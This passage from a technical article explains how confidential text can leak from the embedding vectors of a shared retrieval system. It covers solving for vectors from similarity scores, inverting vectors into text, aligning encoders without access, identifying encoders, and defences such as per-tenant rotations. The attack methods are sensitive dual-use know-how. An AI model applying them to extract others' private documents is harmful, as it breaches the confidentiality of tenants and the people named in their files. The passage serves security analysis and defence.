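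No one seems to have published a test of this, and Espiritu and Cash leave attacks through an application's own interface to future work. It could fail if the system rewrites the question before searching, uses another model to re-rank the results, or puts all three notes into the prompt. The analyst could first use made-up words in all three notes to check how the system behaves without a hidden match, then repeat the test with "Halden".

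An attacker might be able to check a short list of names this way. Recovering whole documents is much less realistic, because a chat interface may not offer autocomplete search and takes seconds to answer. At five seconds per question, the 31.8 million searches in the test with 1,000 emails would take about five years.

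## How much text can be recovered from a stored vector?

Someone who can read the storage has the hidden documents' vectors, whereas a co-tenant has to infer what the documents contain from times, counts and scores. The storage reader may also have the text, since Bodea and colleagues found no work on protecting the stored chunks in their survey. Reconstructing text from vectors is worthwhile when the operator protects the text better than the vectors.

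### How vectors reach the wrong party

A vector database writes its index to disk, and anyone who can read that file can read the vectors without sending a query. Chakraborttii and colleagues loaded 5,000 Wikipedia texts into the database ChromaDB and then deleted 500 of them. The database stopped returning the deleted records, but its directory stayed the same size, and they extracted all 500 vectors from the index file. Backups copy the same file. If the shipping company's legal department deletes its memo, the memo's vector may survive on disk and in every earlier backup. Reading a copy of the file does not show up in the database's query logs.

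Bodea and colleagues warn that weak authentication or a wrong permission setting can also expose stored vectors. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) adds that vectors can be exposed while cached in memory or sent between services.

Some interfaces return vectors on purpose. A working tenant filter limits these to vectors from permitted chunks, but an operator may give a monitoring or analytics service every tenant's vectors without the text, assuming that nothing about the text can be learned from them.

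### Solving for a vector from its scores

An attacker who never sees a vector can sometimes calculate it. Let x be a hidden vector with d coordinates, and let q₁, …, q_d be the vectors of d queries that the attacker has embedded. If the system reports every inner product sᵢ = qᵢ · x exactly, the attacker has d linear equations in d unknowns:

Qx = s, and therefore x = Q⁻¹s

The rows of Q are the query vectors. The inverse exists if no query vector is a weighted sum of the others.

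In the two-dimensional example, the legal chunk is (3, 4). The finance analyst's question (4, 3) has an inner product of 24 with it, and a second question at (5, 0) has an inner product of 15. The analyst can write

4x₁ + 3x₂ = 24
5x₁ = 15

The second equation gives x₁ = 3, and the first then gives x₂ = 4. A vector of 768 numbers would take 768 queries, or about 13 minutes at one query a second. If the system reports cosine similarity, the same method gives only the vector's direction, (0.6, 0.8), which is all the search uses.

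Rounding the scores causes the largest errors in the recovered vector when the query vectors are nearly parallel. With the queries (1, 0) and (0, 1), rounding to two decimal places shifts each recovered coordinate by at most 0.005. With the nearly parallel queries (1, 0) and (0.995, 0.1), the true scores against the stored vector (0.6, 0.8) are 0.600 and 0.677. Rounded to 0.60 and 0.68, they give (0.6, 0.83), so a rounding error of 0.003 in the second score becomes an error of 0.03 in the second coordinate. An attacker who can only send text can't choose query vectors freely, and may have to send many extra queries to average out the error.

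Tan and Zhou (2019), in *Do Not Return Similarity*, carried out this attack on face recognition. They had found login systems, including a self-service machine at a Chinese border agency, that displayed how closely a visitor's face matched the stored one. With an encoder that produced 128 numbers, about 53 scores brought the average error below 0.1, whereas faces of different people are typically more than 1.2 apart. Fewer than 128 scores sufficed because the coordinates of face vectors are highly redundant, so text vectors may need more.

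A correct tenant filter normally prevents the attack because it withholds a hidden chunk's score as well as its text. The attack needs an interface that shows scores for documents the user can't open, such as a search page that lists a restricted file's title and relevance beside a button for requesting access.

If the interface hides scores, the attacker can only compare similarities. When a hidden chunk x pushes a permitted chunk y out of the results, the attacker learns that q · x > q · y, which rules out some possible vectors but doesn't reveal the value of q · x. The hypothetical attack with accounts at two tenants could narrow down one similarity this way, but the attacker would then have to repeat it for hundreds of queries.

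The attacker also needs the right encoder to compute the query vectors. Tan and Zhou's attack became less accurate with a different encoder, and each score beyond the 33rd made the result worse. But keeping the encoder's name secret is weak protection. In *Embedding Inference Attack*, Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte (2026) identified the encoder from a list of candidates in systems that search public documents. They compared which documents came back for unusual queries, such as random strings of letters, and needed neither scores nor ranks.

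### From sets of words to repeated correction

An encoder cannot be run backwards, so an attacker normally trains a second model to turn vectors into text. The training data are pairs of texts and their vectors, which anyone who can use the encoder can make by embedding millions of public texts. Some later attacks need few pairs or none.

In 2020, Song and Raghunathan showed that such a model could recover a set of words from a vector, but not their order. For the legal chunk, the set might contain "board", "buy", "Halden" and "vote". The storage reader would learn a good deal from these words, but not who is buying whom.

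Three years later, Li, Xu and Song introduced the Generative Embedding Inversion Attack (GEIA), which produces sentences. *ctELM* (Ondov, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes GEIA as converting the vector into the form of a first token and giving it to a GPT-2-type language model, which learns to write the original sentence one token at a time. The model always sees the correct preceding words during training but has only its own output during an attack, so an early mistake can cause errors later in the sentence.

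Vec2Text, which Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues published the same year, checks its work. If the attacker can use the encoder, they can embed any guess and see how far it lands from the target. The attack has four steps:

1. A model called the inverter reads the target vector e and writes a first guess, x⁽⁰⁾.
2. The attacker embeds the current guess x⁽ᵗ⁾ to get its vector ê⁽ᵗ⁾.
3. A second model, the corrector, reads both vectors, their difference and the current guess, and writes a new guess.
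4. The attacker repeats steps 2 and 3 for a set number of rounds or until the guess stops getting closer.

Written as a formula, with C for the corrector, each round computes

x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = C(e, ê⁽ᵗ⁾, e − ê⁽ᵗ⁾, x⁽ᵗ⁾)

Suppose the target is the legal chunk's direction, (0.6, 0.8), and the first guess is a sentence about Halden Marine's budget at (0.8, 0.6). The difference is (−0.2, 0.2). The corrector was trained on many such differences, each paired with the right text, to predict which changes of wording tend to reduce them. It might replace "budget" with "purchase", which moves the guess to about (0.64, 0.77). The attacker can also use beam search, which carries several of the closest guesses forward in each round.

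### Measuring a partial recovery

Researchers score reconstructions in three main ways, which can disagree about how much has leaked. Take the sentence "The board votes on 12 March on buying Halden Marine" and two constructed attempts to recover it:

| Reconstruction | Exact match | Word overlap | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| On 12 March the board decides whether to acquire Halden Marine | No | 0.67 | The date and the target |
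| The board votes on 12 March on buying Hansen Marine | No | 0.90 | The date and a wrong target |

Exact match counts only perfect copies, sometimes ignoring capitals and surrounding spaces. Both attempts fail.

Word overlap, or token F1, combines precision p, the share of the reconstructed words that are right, with recall r, the share of the original words that came back:

F1 = 2pr / (p + r)

The first attempt has 11 words and the original has 10, and they share 7. Precision is 7/11, recall is 7/10 and F1 is 0.67. The second attempt gets nine of ten words right and scores 0.90, although it is missing the name that matters most. Two related measures also consider word order. BLEU, scored from 0 to 100, counts shared runs of up to four words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order.

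Measures of semantic similarity compare the meanings of two texts, using either the cosine between their embeddings or BERTScore, which matches words by their meaning in context. Both attempts would probably score highly, since both are about a board deciding whether to buy a shipping company. Unrelated texts can also score well above zero. Chakraborttii and colleagues found an average BERTScore of 0.606 for pairs of unrelated phrases, so the 0.858 they reported for reconstructed Wikipedia texts is less impressive than it looks.

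None of these measures treats a name or a diagnosis differently from an ordinary word. If 10% of reconstructions match the original exactly, the other 90% could be nonsense or close paraphrases with every fact intact.

### What the reproduction confirmed

The published results for Vec2Text were so much better than earlier ones that Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, set out to check them. On 32-token texts, Vec2Text had reached a BLEU score of 97.3, compared with 1.0 for GEIA. They ran the published models on 1,000 samples per dataset. With GTR-base, an open encoder, and passages cut to 32 tokens, their results were close to the originals or better:

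| Attack | BLEU, original | BLEU, reproduced | Exact match, original | Exact match, reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First guess only | 31.9 | 31.4 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 correction | 50.7 | 49.4 | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| 50 corrections | 85.4 | 84.6 | 40.6% | 59.1% |
| 50 corrections with beam search | 97.3 | 98.5 | 92.0% | 94.0% |

The repeated checking accounts for nearly all the exact recoveries. Without it, the inverter reproduced at most 1% of the texts exactly, even with beam search.

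Seputis and colleagues also confirmed the results for passages of about 81 tokens embedded with text-embedding-ada-002, an older OpenAI encoder. Even with 50 corrections and beam search, they recovered only 8.1% of those texts exactly, compared with 8.0% in the original study.

The main limit found in the replication is text length. Each inversion model worked best on texts as long as those in its training data. The model for ada-002, trained on texts of up to 128 tokens, recovered only 4.8% of 32-token passages exactly. The original study reported 60.9%, but it used a separate 32-token model that was never released, so the two figures don't contradict each other. Someone who can read the stored vectors but doesn't know the chunk length may need several models.

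Results were also weaker on unfamiliar kinds of text, though short questions from the website Quora, at about 16 tokens, still gave a BLEU score of 95.1. Biomedical texts of about 127 tokens scored 8.6, compared with 22.8 in the original study, and news articles scored 7.9, compared with 14.5. Seputis and colleagues suspect that the original study used better-trained versions of the model for some tests, and as few as 90 samples.

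The next experiment tested Vec2Text on passwords from a leaked list, which it had not been trained to recover, using 1,000 at each of three levels of strength. The model for ada-002 recovered 36% of the easy passwords exactly, 22% of the medium ones and 4% of the hard ones. The model for GTR-base recovered none. A password has little meaning for an encoder to summarise, so the ada-002 vectors evidently kept some of the spelling.

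### Three encoders and five kinds of text

Elaasar and Lopes extended Vec2Text to two newer commercial encoders, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed, and tested both alongside GTR-base. They trained a new inverter and corrector for each encoder on about 8.8 million short web passages. Training took 32 to 62 hours on five GPUs, which a small company or a determined individual could manage with rented hardware.

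They tested five kinds of English text with 800 samples of each, all 60–80 characters long. The instructions came from a public collection of prompts. A language model reworded the general ones to make the paraphrased set, and the health-related ones contained words such as "disease" or "patient". The attack made up to five corrections, without beam search across candidate texts. These are the shares that matched the original exactly, ignoring capitals and surrounding spaces:

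| Text | text-embedding-3-small | mistral-embed | GTR-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 47.4% | 31.6% | 14.8% |
| General instructions | 24.5% | 18.5% | 11.1% |
| Paraphrased instructions | 19.8% | 12.6% | 8.1% |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4% | 9.9% | 9.0% |
| Short code snippets | 9.8% | 7.0% | 6.0% |

The experiment doesn't establish that longer vectors leak more. The encoders rank in the same order in every row, and that order follows the length of their vectors (1,536, 1,024 and 768 numbers). But the encoders differ in other ways too, and GTR-base had a higher BLEU score than mistral-embed on paraphrased instructions (24.4 against 13.8).

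Elaasar and Lopes caution that they tested one configuration of one attack, with a single training run for each encoder, so their figures don't show which encoders are more private in general. With 800 samples, the random choice of texts could shift the 47.4% figure by about 3.5 percentage points either way, and a second training run might shift it further.

A stronger attack could also exceed these rates. The reproduction recovered 94% of 32-token texts from GTR-base vectors, compared with at most 14.8% of the mostly shorter texts here. The two studies used different training data and test texts, and the reproduction also allowed ten times as many corrections and used beam search. With more corrections and beam search, an attacker might do considerably better than 47.4% on text-embedding-3-small vectors.

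Predictable wording may have helped the attack recover the health-related instructions, many of which follow patterns such as "What are the symptoms of...". Elaasar and Lopes didn't run the attack on shuffled vectors, which would have shown how much a model can guess from such patterns. But a model that knew only the pattern would still have to guess the disease, so predictable wording is unlikely to explain the whole result. The health-related texts were ordinary prompts, and Elaasar and Lopes warn against applying the figure to clinical notes.

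A text of 60–80 characters is about as long as a question and much shorter than most chunks. The results therefore apply most directly to stored queries, which an operator might keep in a log or cache. Queries can be as sensitive as the documents. Raelijohn and colleagues give the example of pupils who mention a relative's medical condition while asking a homework system for help.

### Names and diagnoses in inexact reconstructions

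In one example from Elaasar and Lopes, the original question was "What are the early warning signs of type 2 diabetes in adults?" The attack produced "What are early signs of type 2 diabetes in adults?" from its mistral-embed vector. This output fails exact match, although the disease and age group are correct. The attack produced a question about the symptoms and treatment of type 2 diabetes from the text-embedding-3-small vector, which changes what the person asked but still names the disease. These are selected examples, and the study didn't measure how often such details were recovered.

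Chakraborttii and colleagues tested this by running the public Vec2Text model on the vectors of 98 Wikipedia biographies of living people. The average ROUGE-L score was only 0.185, so most of the wording was wrong. The reconstructions still contained 25.5% of the people's names, 46.4% of the places and 44.7% of affiliations such as nationality or religion, but only 6.2% of the organisations. Recovering a quarter of the names could be valuable to an attacker who can read the stored vectors. The output doesn't show which names are correct, but the attacker can get a rough idea by comparing each reconstruction's vector with the stored one.

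A language model may also produce some famous names and common places by default. A stricter test used the 50 deleted records whose names and places appeared nowhere in the remaining data, and the attack recovered at least one name or place from 9 of these records.

The same attack recovered almost nothing from 100 real intensive-care notes, with a ROUGE-L score below 0.01. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 118 papers on protecting RAG systems, argues that such a score reflects a weak attacker, since the public model had trained on general text and struggled with medical shorthand. An attacker who trained on similar notes might do much better. An operator who tests a vector store with an off-the-shelf model and gets gibberish therefore learns little about how safe the vectors are.

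### Chunks of several hundred tokens

A vector has the same number of coordinates whether the chunk has 15 tokens or 500, and it has enough raw capacity for either. A token from a vocabulary of about 32,000 carries at most 15 bits, so 512 tokens carry at most 7,680 bits, while a vector of 768 numbers at 32 bits each can hold 24,576. But encoders are trained to keep information that helps with search, so they may lose details that seldom help, such as an exact price or the order of two clauses.

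Ondov and colleagues provide the best recent evidence on longer texts, using clinical trial abstracts that averaged 304 tokens. They built their system, ctELM, to explore and generate text, not as an attack. It uses a small adapter to connect an encoder to Llama 3.1, a language model with eight billion parameters. The adapter converts a vector into a form the model can process alongside ordinary words. They trained ctELM on vectors from about 190,000 abstracts.

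Each reconstruction's score is the cosine between its embedding and that of the original text. The published Vec2Text model scored 0.70, and further training on longer abstracts raised this to 0.77. ctELM scored up to 0.87, but the comparison is rough because it used a different encoder.

A cosine of 0.87 can overstate how much of the text was recovered. When a language model judged whether the reconstruction described the same trial as the original, including its condition, treatment and participants, a version of ctELM scored 0.34 out of 1, though it scored 0.92 for writing quality. In a manual review of 25 outputs, Ondov and colleagues found that some drugs had been replaced by closely related ones, such as granisetron for tropisetron, that a trial's 463 patients had become 1,000, and that some statistical results were missing.

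By analogy, a storage reader who inverted the vector for a long chunk of the Halden Marine memo might get a fluent account of one shipping company buying another, with an invented price and the wrong date. The topic alone could be worth money to a trader. The false details are harder to spot than in a garbled reconstruction because they read as well as the true ones.

Shorter chunks are easier to invert. When Ondov and colleagues embedded each section of an abstract separately and joined the reconstructions, the published Vec2Text model's score rose from 0.70 to 0.82 without further training. An operator who splits documents finely to improve search, or stores a vector for every sentence as well as one for the whole chunk, probably makes the text easier to recover. *ctELM* doesn't include an exact-match rate, and no study in this group measured how many names or figures survive in chunks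 of 300–500 tokens.

### Learning facts without rebuilding the text

A storage reader often wants to know only one thing about a document and may not need to reconstruct the text to learn it. If the reader has access to the encoder, the simplest method is to search the stolen vectors without the tenant filter. The question about buying Halden Marine had a similarity of 0.96 with the legal chunk, and the storage reader can see that score. If the memo follows a known template, the reader can also embed one version for each possible target and see which is closest to the stored vector. Neither method requires training a model.

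Attribute inference goes further and trains a classifier to predict a property such as a patient's sex or a document's type. The attacker collects texts with known labels, embeds them, and fits a rule to their vectors. In its simplest form, the rule predicts "yes" for a vector v when

w · v + b > 0

where w is a direction in the vector space and b sets the threshold. A test in *Pointing the Way, Hiding the Destination* (2026), a study of private search, follows this approach. It divides the labelled data into 60% for training the attacker's classifiers, 20% for choosing the best one, and 20% that stand in for the victim's data and supply the final score. Keeping the victim's share separate matters, because a classifier can score well on its own training examples without having learned anything general.

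Ondov and colleagues found directions of this kind for the sex and age of trial participants. They fitted the direction for sex to just 100 abstracts, half of which a language model had rewritten to swap men and women. When they moved a trial's vector far enough along this direction, ctELM described a trial with participants of the other sex. This suggests that a short calculation could extract the participants' sex from a vector, but they didn't report how accurately the direction classifies unaltered vectors.

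The clearest success rates come from images. Chakraborttii and colleagues compared each deleted image vector with its five nearest labelled vectors. This identified the right person among 158 in 99% of cases, and the right type of tissue in every medical image. The attacker never rebuilt a picture, but needed labelled pictures of the same people or tissues. Text chunks mix many facts in one vector, so these rates may not carry over to text.

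An operator can measure the risk for a particular store by splitting the data the same way. If a classifier trained on some of the vectors can predict a sensitive label, such as a diagnosis or the existence of a lawsuit, for documents it hasn't seen, the vectors expose that label even if every attempt to reconstruct the text fails.

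## Can text be recovered without the encoder or matching examples?

The most accurate inversions, including those by Elaasar and Lopes, assume that the attacker knows which encoder produced the stolen vectors and can send it any text. An operator could use a private encoder that nobody outside the company can query, but whether this prevents inversion depends on what else the attacker has.

### What the attacker starts with

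An aligned pair here is a text and its vector from the encoder under attack. Attackers who can't query the encoder can get such pairs only if they leak.

*Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack* (Huang, Tsai and colleagues) uses leaked pairs of texts and embeddings to train a substitute for an encoder the attacker can't query. *ALGEN* (Chen, Xu and Bjerva, 2025) reduces the number of pairs needed to 1,000 or fewer. *Zero2Text* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) needs no leaked pairs but queries the encoder anew for every text. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts from vectors alone and uses vec2vec to translate them into a different encoder's space.

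| What the attacker holds | Attack | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited encoder queries and training data | Vec2Text, as Elaasar and Lopes used it | Millions of texts to embed and days of GPU time |
| A few aligned pairs | Huang and colleagues' substitute encoder | About 8,000 leaked pairs |
| | Chen and colleagues' ALGEN | Up to 1,000 leaked pairs and public text |
| Encoder queries but no leaked pairs | Kim and colleagues' Zero2Text | About 2,180 queries for each text |
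| Vectors alone | Jha and colleagues' vec2vec | Tens of thousands of vectors, their texts' language and a different encoder |

The order isn't strict, because an attacker with unlimited encoder queries needs no leaked pairs to train Vec2Text. Raelijohn and colleagues list ALGEN as needing only leaked vectors, but it also needs the text that each vector encodes.

In a shared store, a few pairs of text and matching vectors may be easy to get. A co-tenant who obtains a stolen backup already knows the text of their own documents and can look for the matching vectors in it.

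### How a few pairs connect two encoders

Two encoders usually give the same text completely different numbers, but both place texts with similar meanings close together. Similarity of meaning comes from language, so the similarity between "I love your dog" and "I love my cat", an example from *mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025), should depend little on the encoder. If such similarities are about the same in both encoders, one set of vectors is roughly a rotated copy of the other, and multiplying by a single matrix W can convert vectors from one encoder's space to the other's. Finding W is called alignment.

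Let each row of E_V be a stolen vector v whose text the attacker knows, and let the same row of E_A be the vector a that the attacker's own encoder gives that text. Least squares picks the W that minimises the total squared error:

Σ |a − vW|²

The solution is

W = (E_Vᵀ E_V)⁻¹ E_Vᵀ E_A

Suppose the finance analyst has a stolen copy of the shipping company's index but can't query its encoder. The analyst can read finance's own chunks, so they know which texts belong to the budget vector (5, 0) and the port fees vector (0, 5). Their own encoder places these texts at (0, 5) and (−5, 0). The formula then gives a quarter turn:

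W = [0 1; −1 0]

Multiplying the stolen vector of the legal chunk by W gives (3, 4)W = (−4, 3). The analyst has never read the memo but now has its vector in the space of an encoder they control. If that encoder places the question about Halden Marine at (−3, 4), the similarity between the question and the memo is 24/25 = 0.96, the same as in the company's system. The analyst can search the stolen vectors with their own questions or run an inversion model built for their own encoder.

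Real encoders agree only approximately, so translated vectors contain errors. If each vector has 768 numbers, it takes at least 768 independent pairs to determine W fully. With fewer, the inverse in the formula doesn't exist, but the pseudoinverse can be used instead, which gives the smallest W among those that fit best.

### ALGEN's results with 1,000 pairs

Chen and colleagues trained a generator on 150,000 public web texts to turn their own encoder's vectors into text, which took three hours on one GPU. They then used leaked pairs to compute W, translated the target vectors with it and passed the results to the generator. Because they trained the generator without the target encoder, an attacker can reuse the same generator against other encoders.

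With 1,000 pairs and 200 test texts, the attack reached a ROUGE-L score of 0.41 on two OpenAI encoders and 0.38–0.46 on four open ones. A perfect copy would score 1. Vec2Text, trained on the same number of pairs, stayed below 0.20. The attack's generator scored only 0.54 on vectors from its own encoder, so a better generator would probably recover more.

Chen and colleagues also describe an attack using a single pair as partly successful. The attack scored about 0.10, but random vectors scored 0.07, so one pair helped the attacker very little. With 30 pairs, the score passed 0.20.

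With 1,000 pairs and an OpenAI encoder, the attack recovered organisations more accurately (F1 score of 0.34) than places (0.16) or dates (0.14). An attacker might therefore be more likely to learn that a memo concerns Halden Marine than to learn when the board votes.

Results fell when the target text differed from the generator's training text. These are the scores for OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, each with 1,000 pairs:

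| Generator's training text | Text under attack | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| English web text | English web text | 0.41 |
| English search passages | English search passages | 0.24 |
| English web text | English search passages | 0.19 |
| English search passages | French search passages | 0.12 |
| English search passages | Spanish search passages | 0.11 |
| English search passages | German search passages | 0.05 |

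The choice of test set affected the score more than the mismatch between training and test domains. Testing on search passages instead of web text lowered the score from 0.41 to 0.24, even when the generator had trained on search passages. Training the generator on web text instead lowered it by only another 0.05.

The scores across languages understate the leak, because the generator often writes the right content in the wrong language. It turned a French text about an organic compound containing only carbon into "a chemical compound composed of carbon". The output shares almost no words with the original, but an English-speaking attacker may find it more useful than the French. Translating the output back into the target language removed only part of the difference in scores.

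### Fitting a new map for every text

A map fitted on web text may be inaccurate for medical abstracts. Zero2Text avoids this by fitting a separate map for each stolen vector while it writes the text:

1. A small language model proposes many possible next words for the text so far.
2. The attacker's own encoder embeds each candidate, and the current map estimates the vector that the target encoder would give it.
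3. The attacker sends only the most promising candidates to the target encoder and uses the returned vectors to improve the map.
4. The attacker scores all the candidates again, keeps the ten best and repeats the process, for up to 32 tokens.

The map goes in the opposite direction from ALGEN's, from the attacker's space to the target's. If E holds the attacker's vectors and Ẽ holds those returned by the target encoder, then

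W = (EᵀE + λI)⁻¹ EᵀẼ

This is ridge regression. The small added term λI, a multiple of the identity matrix, ensures that the inverse exists even in the early rounds, when there are few pairs. Each candidate's score combines how likely it is under the language model with how close its estimated vector is to the stolen one. The weight on closeness increases as the map's estimates improve.

Kim and colleagues tested Zero2Text on 200 search passages and 200 medical texts. For two newer OpenAI encoders, text-embedding-3-small and text-embedding-3-large, its ROUGE-L was 0.26 on the search passages and 0.25–0.26 on the medical texts. It therefore did almost as well on specialised text, although most of the wording was wrong in both cases. ALGEN, aligned with 1,000 pairs of general web text, scored 0.14–0.15 on the same tests. In one example with an open encoder, Zero2Text recovered the name of a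 communication protocol, BACnet, and its use in building automation, but worded the sentence differently.

The comparison allowed each earlier attack only 1,000 training pairs, far fewer than Vec2Text normally uses, so it shows which attack works best with few pairs, not which would recover the most text when the attacker can query the encoder freely. Zero2Text sent an average of 2,180 text fragments to the encoder for each reconstruction. At that rate, an attacker making about 4,000 reconstructions would send as many fragments as Elaasar and Lopes had training passages. The method therefore suits someone who wants a few particular texts, perhaps found by searching the stolen vectors.

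The attack by Kim and colleagues also fails against a private encoder. They call the target model unknown, but the attacker must still be able to send it text and receive vectors.

### Starting from vectors alone

vec2vec needs neither pairs nor access to the encoder that produced the stolen vectors. The attacker embeds their own texts with a different encoder and trains a network to translate between the two spaces.

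A second network learns to distinguish translated vectors from real ones, and training adjusts the translator until they are hard to tell apart. This alone could still match the wrong texts, so training adds further conditions. If F₁ translates a vector x into the known space and F₂ translates it back, the result should be close to the start:

F₂(F₁(x)) ≈ x

Translation should also preserve the similarities between vectors. When Jha and colleagues dropped either condition in one test, the share of vectors matched to the right text fell from 91% to zero.

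For the main experiments, they trained on one million 64-token passages per encoder, with no passage in both sets. The passages came from questions and Wikipedia answers. To test a translation, they checked whether the correct vector was the closest of 8,192 candidates to the translated one, or of 800 for tweets. GTR, GTE, E5, Stella and Granite are open encoders.

| Translation | Wikipedia text | Tweets | Medical records |
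|---|---|---|---|
| GTE to Stella | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Granite to GTR | 99% | 99% | 60% |
| GTR to GTE | 93% | 96% | 12% |
| GTR to E5 | 84% | 53% | 1% |

The first row is less impressive than it looks because GTE and Stella are both built on BERT, and their vectors matched perfectly without any translation. The other rows show that vec2vec can translate between unrelated encoders, but its accuracy can collapse on specialised text.

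Translated vectors keep some meaning even when exact matching fails, but in a test on medical records, the attack was much less accurate than with the right encoder. For records translated from GTR to GTE, the correct vector ranked about 280th out of 8,192 on average. Jha and colleagues also compared the translated vectors with 2,673 disease descriptions. At least one of the ten closest descriptions was correct for 28% of records, compared with 5% without translation and 100% with vectors from GTE itself.

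In the best-known result, inverting translated vectors revealed information about as many as 80% of emails. This figure comes from the best pair of encoders, tested on 50 Enron emails. A language model judged whether each reconstruction leaked "any information", so getting the general subject right could be enough. From an email headed "Enron Bashing on Frontline", the attack produced a phrase about an employee complaint to the public, with a garbled but recognisable company name.

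vec2vec also needs many vectors. In a translation from GTE to GTR, it matched 1% of texts correctly with 10,000 GTE vectors, 81% with 50,000 and 92% with a million. Training took between one and seven days on a GPU and often failed. For unrelated encoders, only 3 of 15 runs reached 80% accuracy within a fixed training time. An attacker without pairs can't measure accuracy directly, which makes it harder to recognise a successful run.

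### A cheaper way to align without pairs

Dar avoided much of this computation by going back to a single matrix. The method, mini-vec2vec, groups each set of vectors into 20 clusters, then matches clusters across the sets so that the similarities among clusters in one set agree as closely as possible with those in the other.

Suppose the attacker's encoder gives clusters about contracts and budgets a similarity of 0.7, contracts and ships 0.4, and budgets and ships 0.2. Among three unlabelled clusters of stolen vectors, A and B have a similarity of 0.2, A and C 0.7, and B and C 0.4. These similarities match only if A is about budgets, B about ships and C about contracts. The method uses such matches to form rough pairs, computes W from them, and then improves W step by step.

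Mini-vec2vec matched 96–100% of texts correctly for every pair of encoders Dar tested, using about 26,000 vectors for each encoder. Each run took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, and failures were rare. But Dar drew both sets of texts from the same public dataset. An attacker would have to build the second set from public text that resembles a company's confidential files, because they can't sample the files themselves.

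Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, tested a harder case, aligning image encoders with caption encoders. An improved version of the cluster method placed the correct match in the top 15% of candidates on average, while vec2vec generally performed close to chance. A rough alignment was possible even when the images and captions came from different datasets. Two text encoders should be easier to align, but a rough alignment would help an attacker find topics more than recover wording.

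### Is the encoder really a secret?

These limits protect the text only if the attacker can't identify and query the encoder. Many operators use a public or commercial model, and Raelijohn and colleagues point out that OpenAI and Cohere publish lists of the encoders they offer.

A storage reader can narrow the list of possible encoders by counting the numbers in a vector. Of the 13 open encoders that Raelijohn and colleagues studied, four produce 384 numbers, six produce 768, two produce 1,024 and one produces 2,560. With one aligned pair, the reader can then identify the encoder by embedding the known text with each remaining candidate and checking which one reproduces the stored vector. Without a pair, the reader could try the same test with public documents that the store is likely to contain, such as a standard contract.

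The Embedding Inference Attack, by Raelijohn and colleagues, identifies an encoder from search results without any vectors. The attacker needs a copy of the documents being searched, a list of encoders that includes the one in use, and a system that shows which documents it retrieved. The attacker runs the same query through each encoder on the list and rules out those that return different documents. The attack doesn't recover any text.

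On 7,400 public passages, 1,249 of 7,433 generated questions were each enough to distinguish all 13 encoders when the system returned three documents, and 4,547 were when it returned five. Each of the 11 random strings tested was also enough, and nine still were when a second model re-ranked the results.

An attacker wouldn't have every document in a private shared store. A co-tenant could perhaps use their own department's files instead if the system filters before it searches. They would have to split the files into chunks the same way the system does, and Raelijohn and colleagues didn't test how chunk size affects the attack.

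Dropping results below a minimum similarity makes identification harder. A threshold of 0.6 left only 194 useful generated questions and no useful random strings. Filtering did not reduce search quality for E5-large-v2, but it cut recall among the top 1,000 results from 0.54 to 0.02 for LaBSE, a multilingual encoder.

### The case for lower risk

An encoder that a company trains itself and lets nobody else query offers more protection than a public one whose name is kept secret. Vec2Text and Zero2Text can't be used against it, and it won't be on any list of candidate encoders. But many private encoders start from a public model. GTE and E5 share a base model, and even on medical records their vectors matched correctly 98% of the time without translation. A lightly fine-tuned encoder might therefore stay close enough to its public original that an attacker could use the original instead, though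 none of these studies tested this.

The experiments also favour the attacker by using short texts. Zero2Text generates at most 32 tokens and vec2vec was trained on 64-token passages, while a RAG chunk often has several hundred tokens. In tests by Seputis and colleagues, even Vec2Text performed worse on unfamiliar text lengths.

All these inversion attacks also require the vectors themselves, and they matter mainly where the operator protects the text better than the vectors.

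A small store offers some protection against alignment without pairs, since vec2vec had almost no success with 10,000 vectors. That protection weakens if pairs leak, for example through debugging logs that record a text beside its vector. Every tenant who uploads documents already has the texts and needs only the matching vectors to form pairs.

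## Do rotating or blurring the vectors protect the text?

An operator that can't rule out a stolen backup can alter the vectors before storing them. It can apply a secret transformation, such as a rotation, so that a thief's inversion model no longer fits them, or add noise in the hope of blurring the wording while keeping the topic.

Search depends on the distances between vectors, so rotation, blurring or any other alteration has to leave those distances roughly intact. Someone who can read the storage and knows what one chunk is about can therefore still guess that its nearest neighbours cover the same subject.

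### A different rotation for each tenant

A rotation multiplies each vector by a matrix R with the property RᵀR = I, where I is the identity matrix. Inner products therefore stay the same:

(Rq) · (Rd) = qᵀRᵀRd = q · d

A quarter turn moves the finance analyst's question from (4, 3) to (−3, 4) and the legal chunk from (3, 4) to (−4, 3). Their inner product is still 24 and their similarity is still 0.96. A database can therefore search rotated vectors without knowing the rotation R, as long as someone applies R to the question too.

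Giving each tenant its own secret rotation can also keep tenants apart. A trusted server holds the keys, rotates each chunk with its tenant's key before storing it, and rotates each question with the asker's key. Suppose the legal department's key is the quarter turn and finance's is a half turn. The analyst's question becomes (−4, −3), and its similarity to the stored legal chunk falls from 0.96 to (16 − 9)/25 = 0.28. Finance's chunks get the same half turn as the question, so their scores stay at 0.80 and 0.60.

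In two dimensions, a pair of keys could by chance fail to separate the tenants' vectors. In hundreds of dimensions, independent random rotations leave vectors from different tenants nearly perpendicular, with a typical similarity of about 1/√d for d dimensions, or 0.04 when d is 768.

Some designs replace this likelihood with a guarantee by adding an anchor, a block of extra coordinates that is the same for all of a tenant's vectors. Nouyep, Puys and Salva (2026), in *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality*, derive how large it must be. For a vector e of length 1 under policy p (the rule for who may read it), the database stores

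u_p(e) = [R_p e ; M a_p]

where a_p is the policy's anchor direction and M its size. Each anchor direction has length 1 and is perpendicular to all the others, so the block needs at least one coordinate per policy.

For a question q and a chunk e under the same policy, the inner product is q · e + M². Under different policies, the anchors contribute nothing and only R_p q · R_p′ e remains. All the stored vectors have the same length, √(1 + M²), so dividing by it doesn't change the order. A permitted chunk scores at least M² − 1 before this division, and a forbidden one at most 1. Every permitted chunk therefore ranks above every forbidden one if M² − 1 > 1, which means

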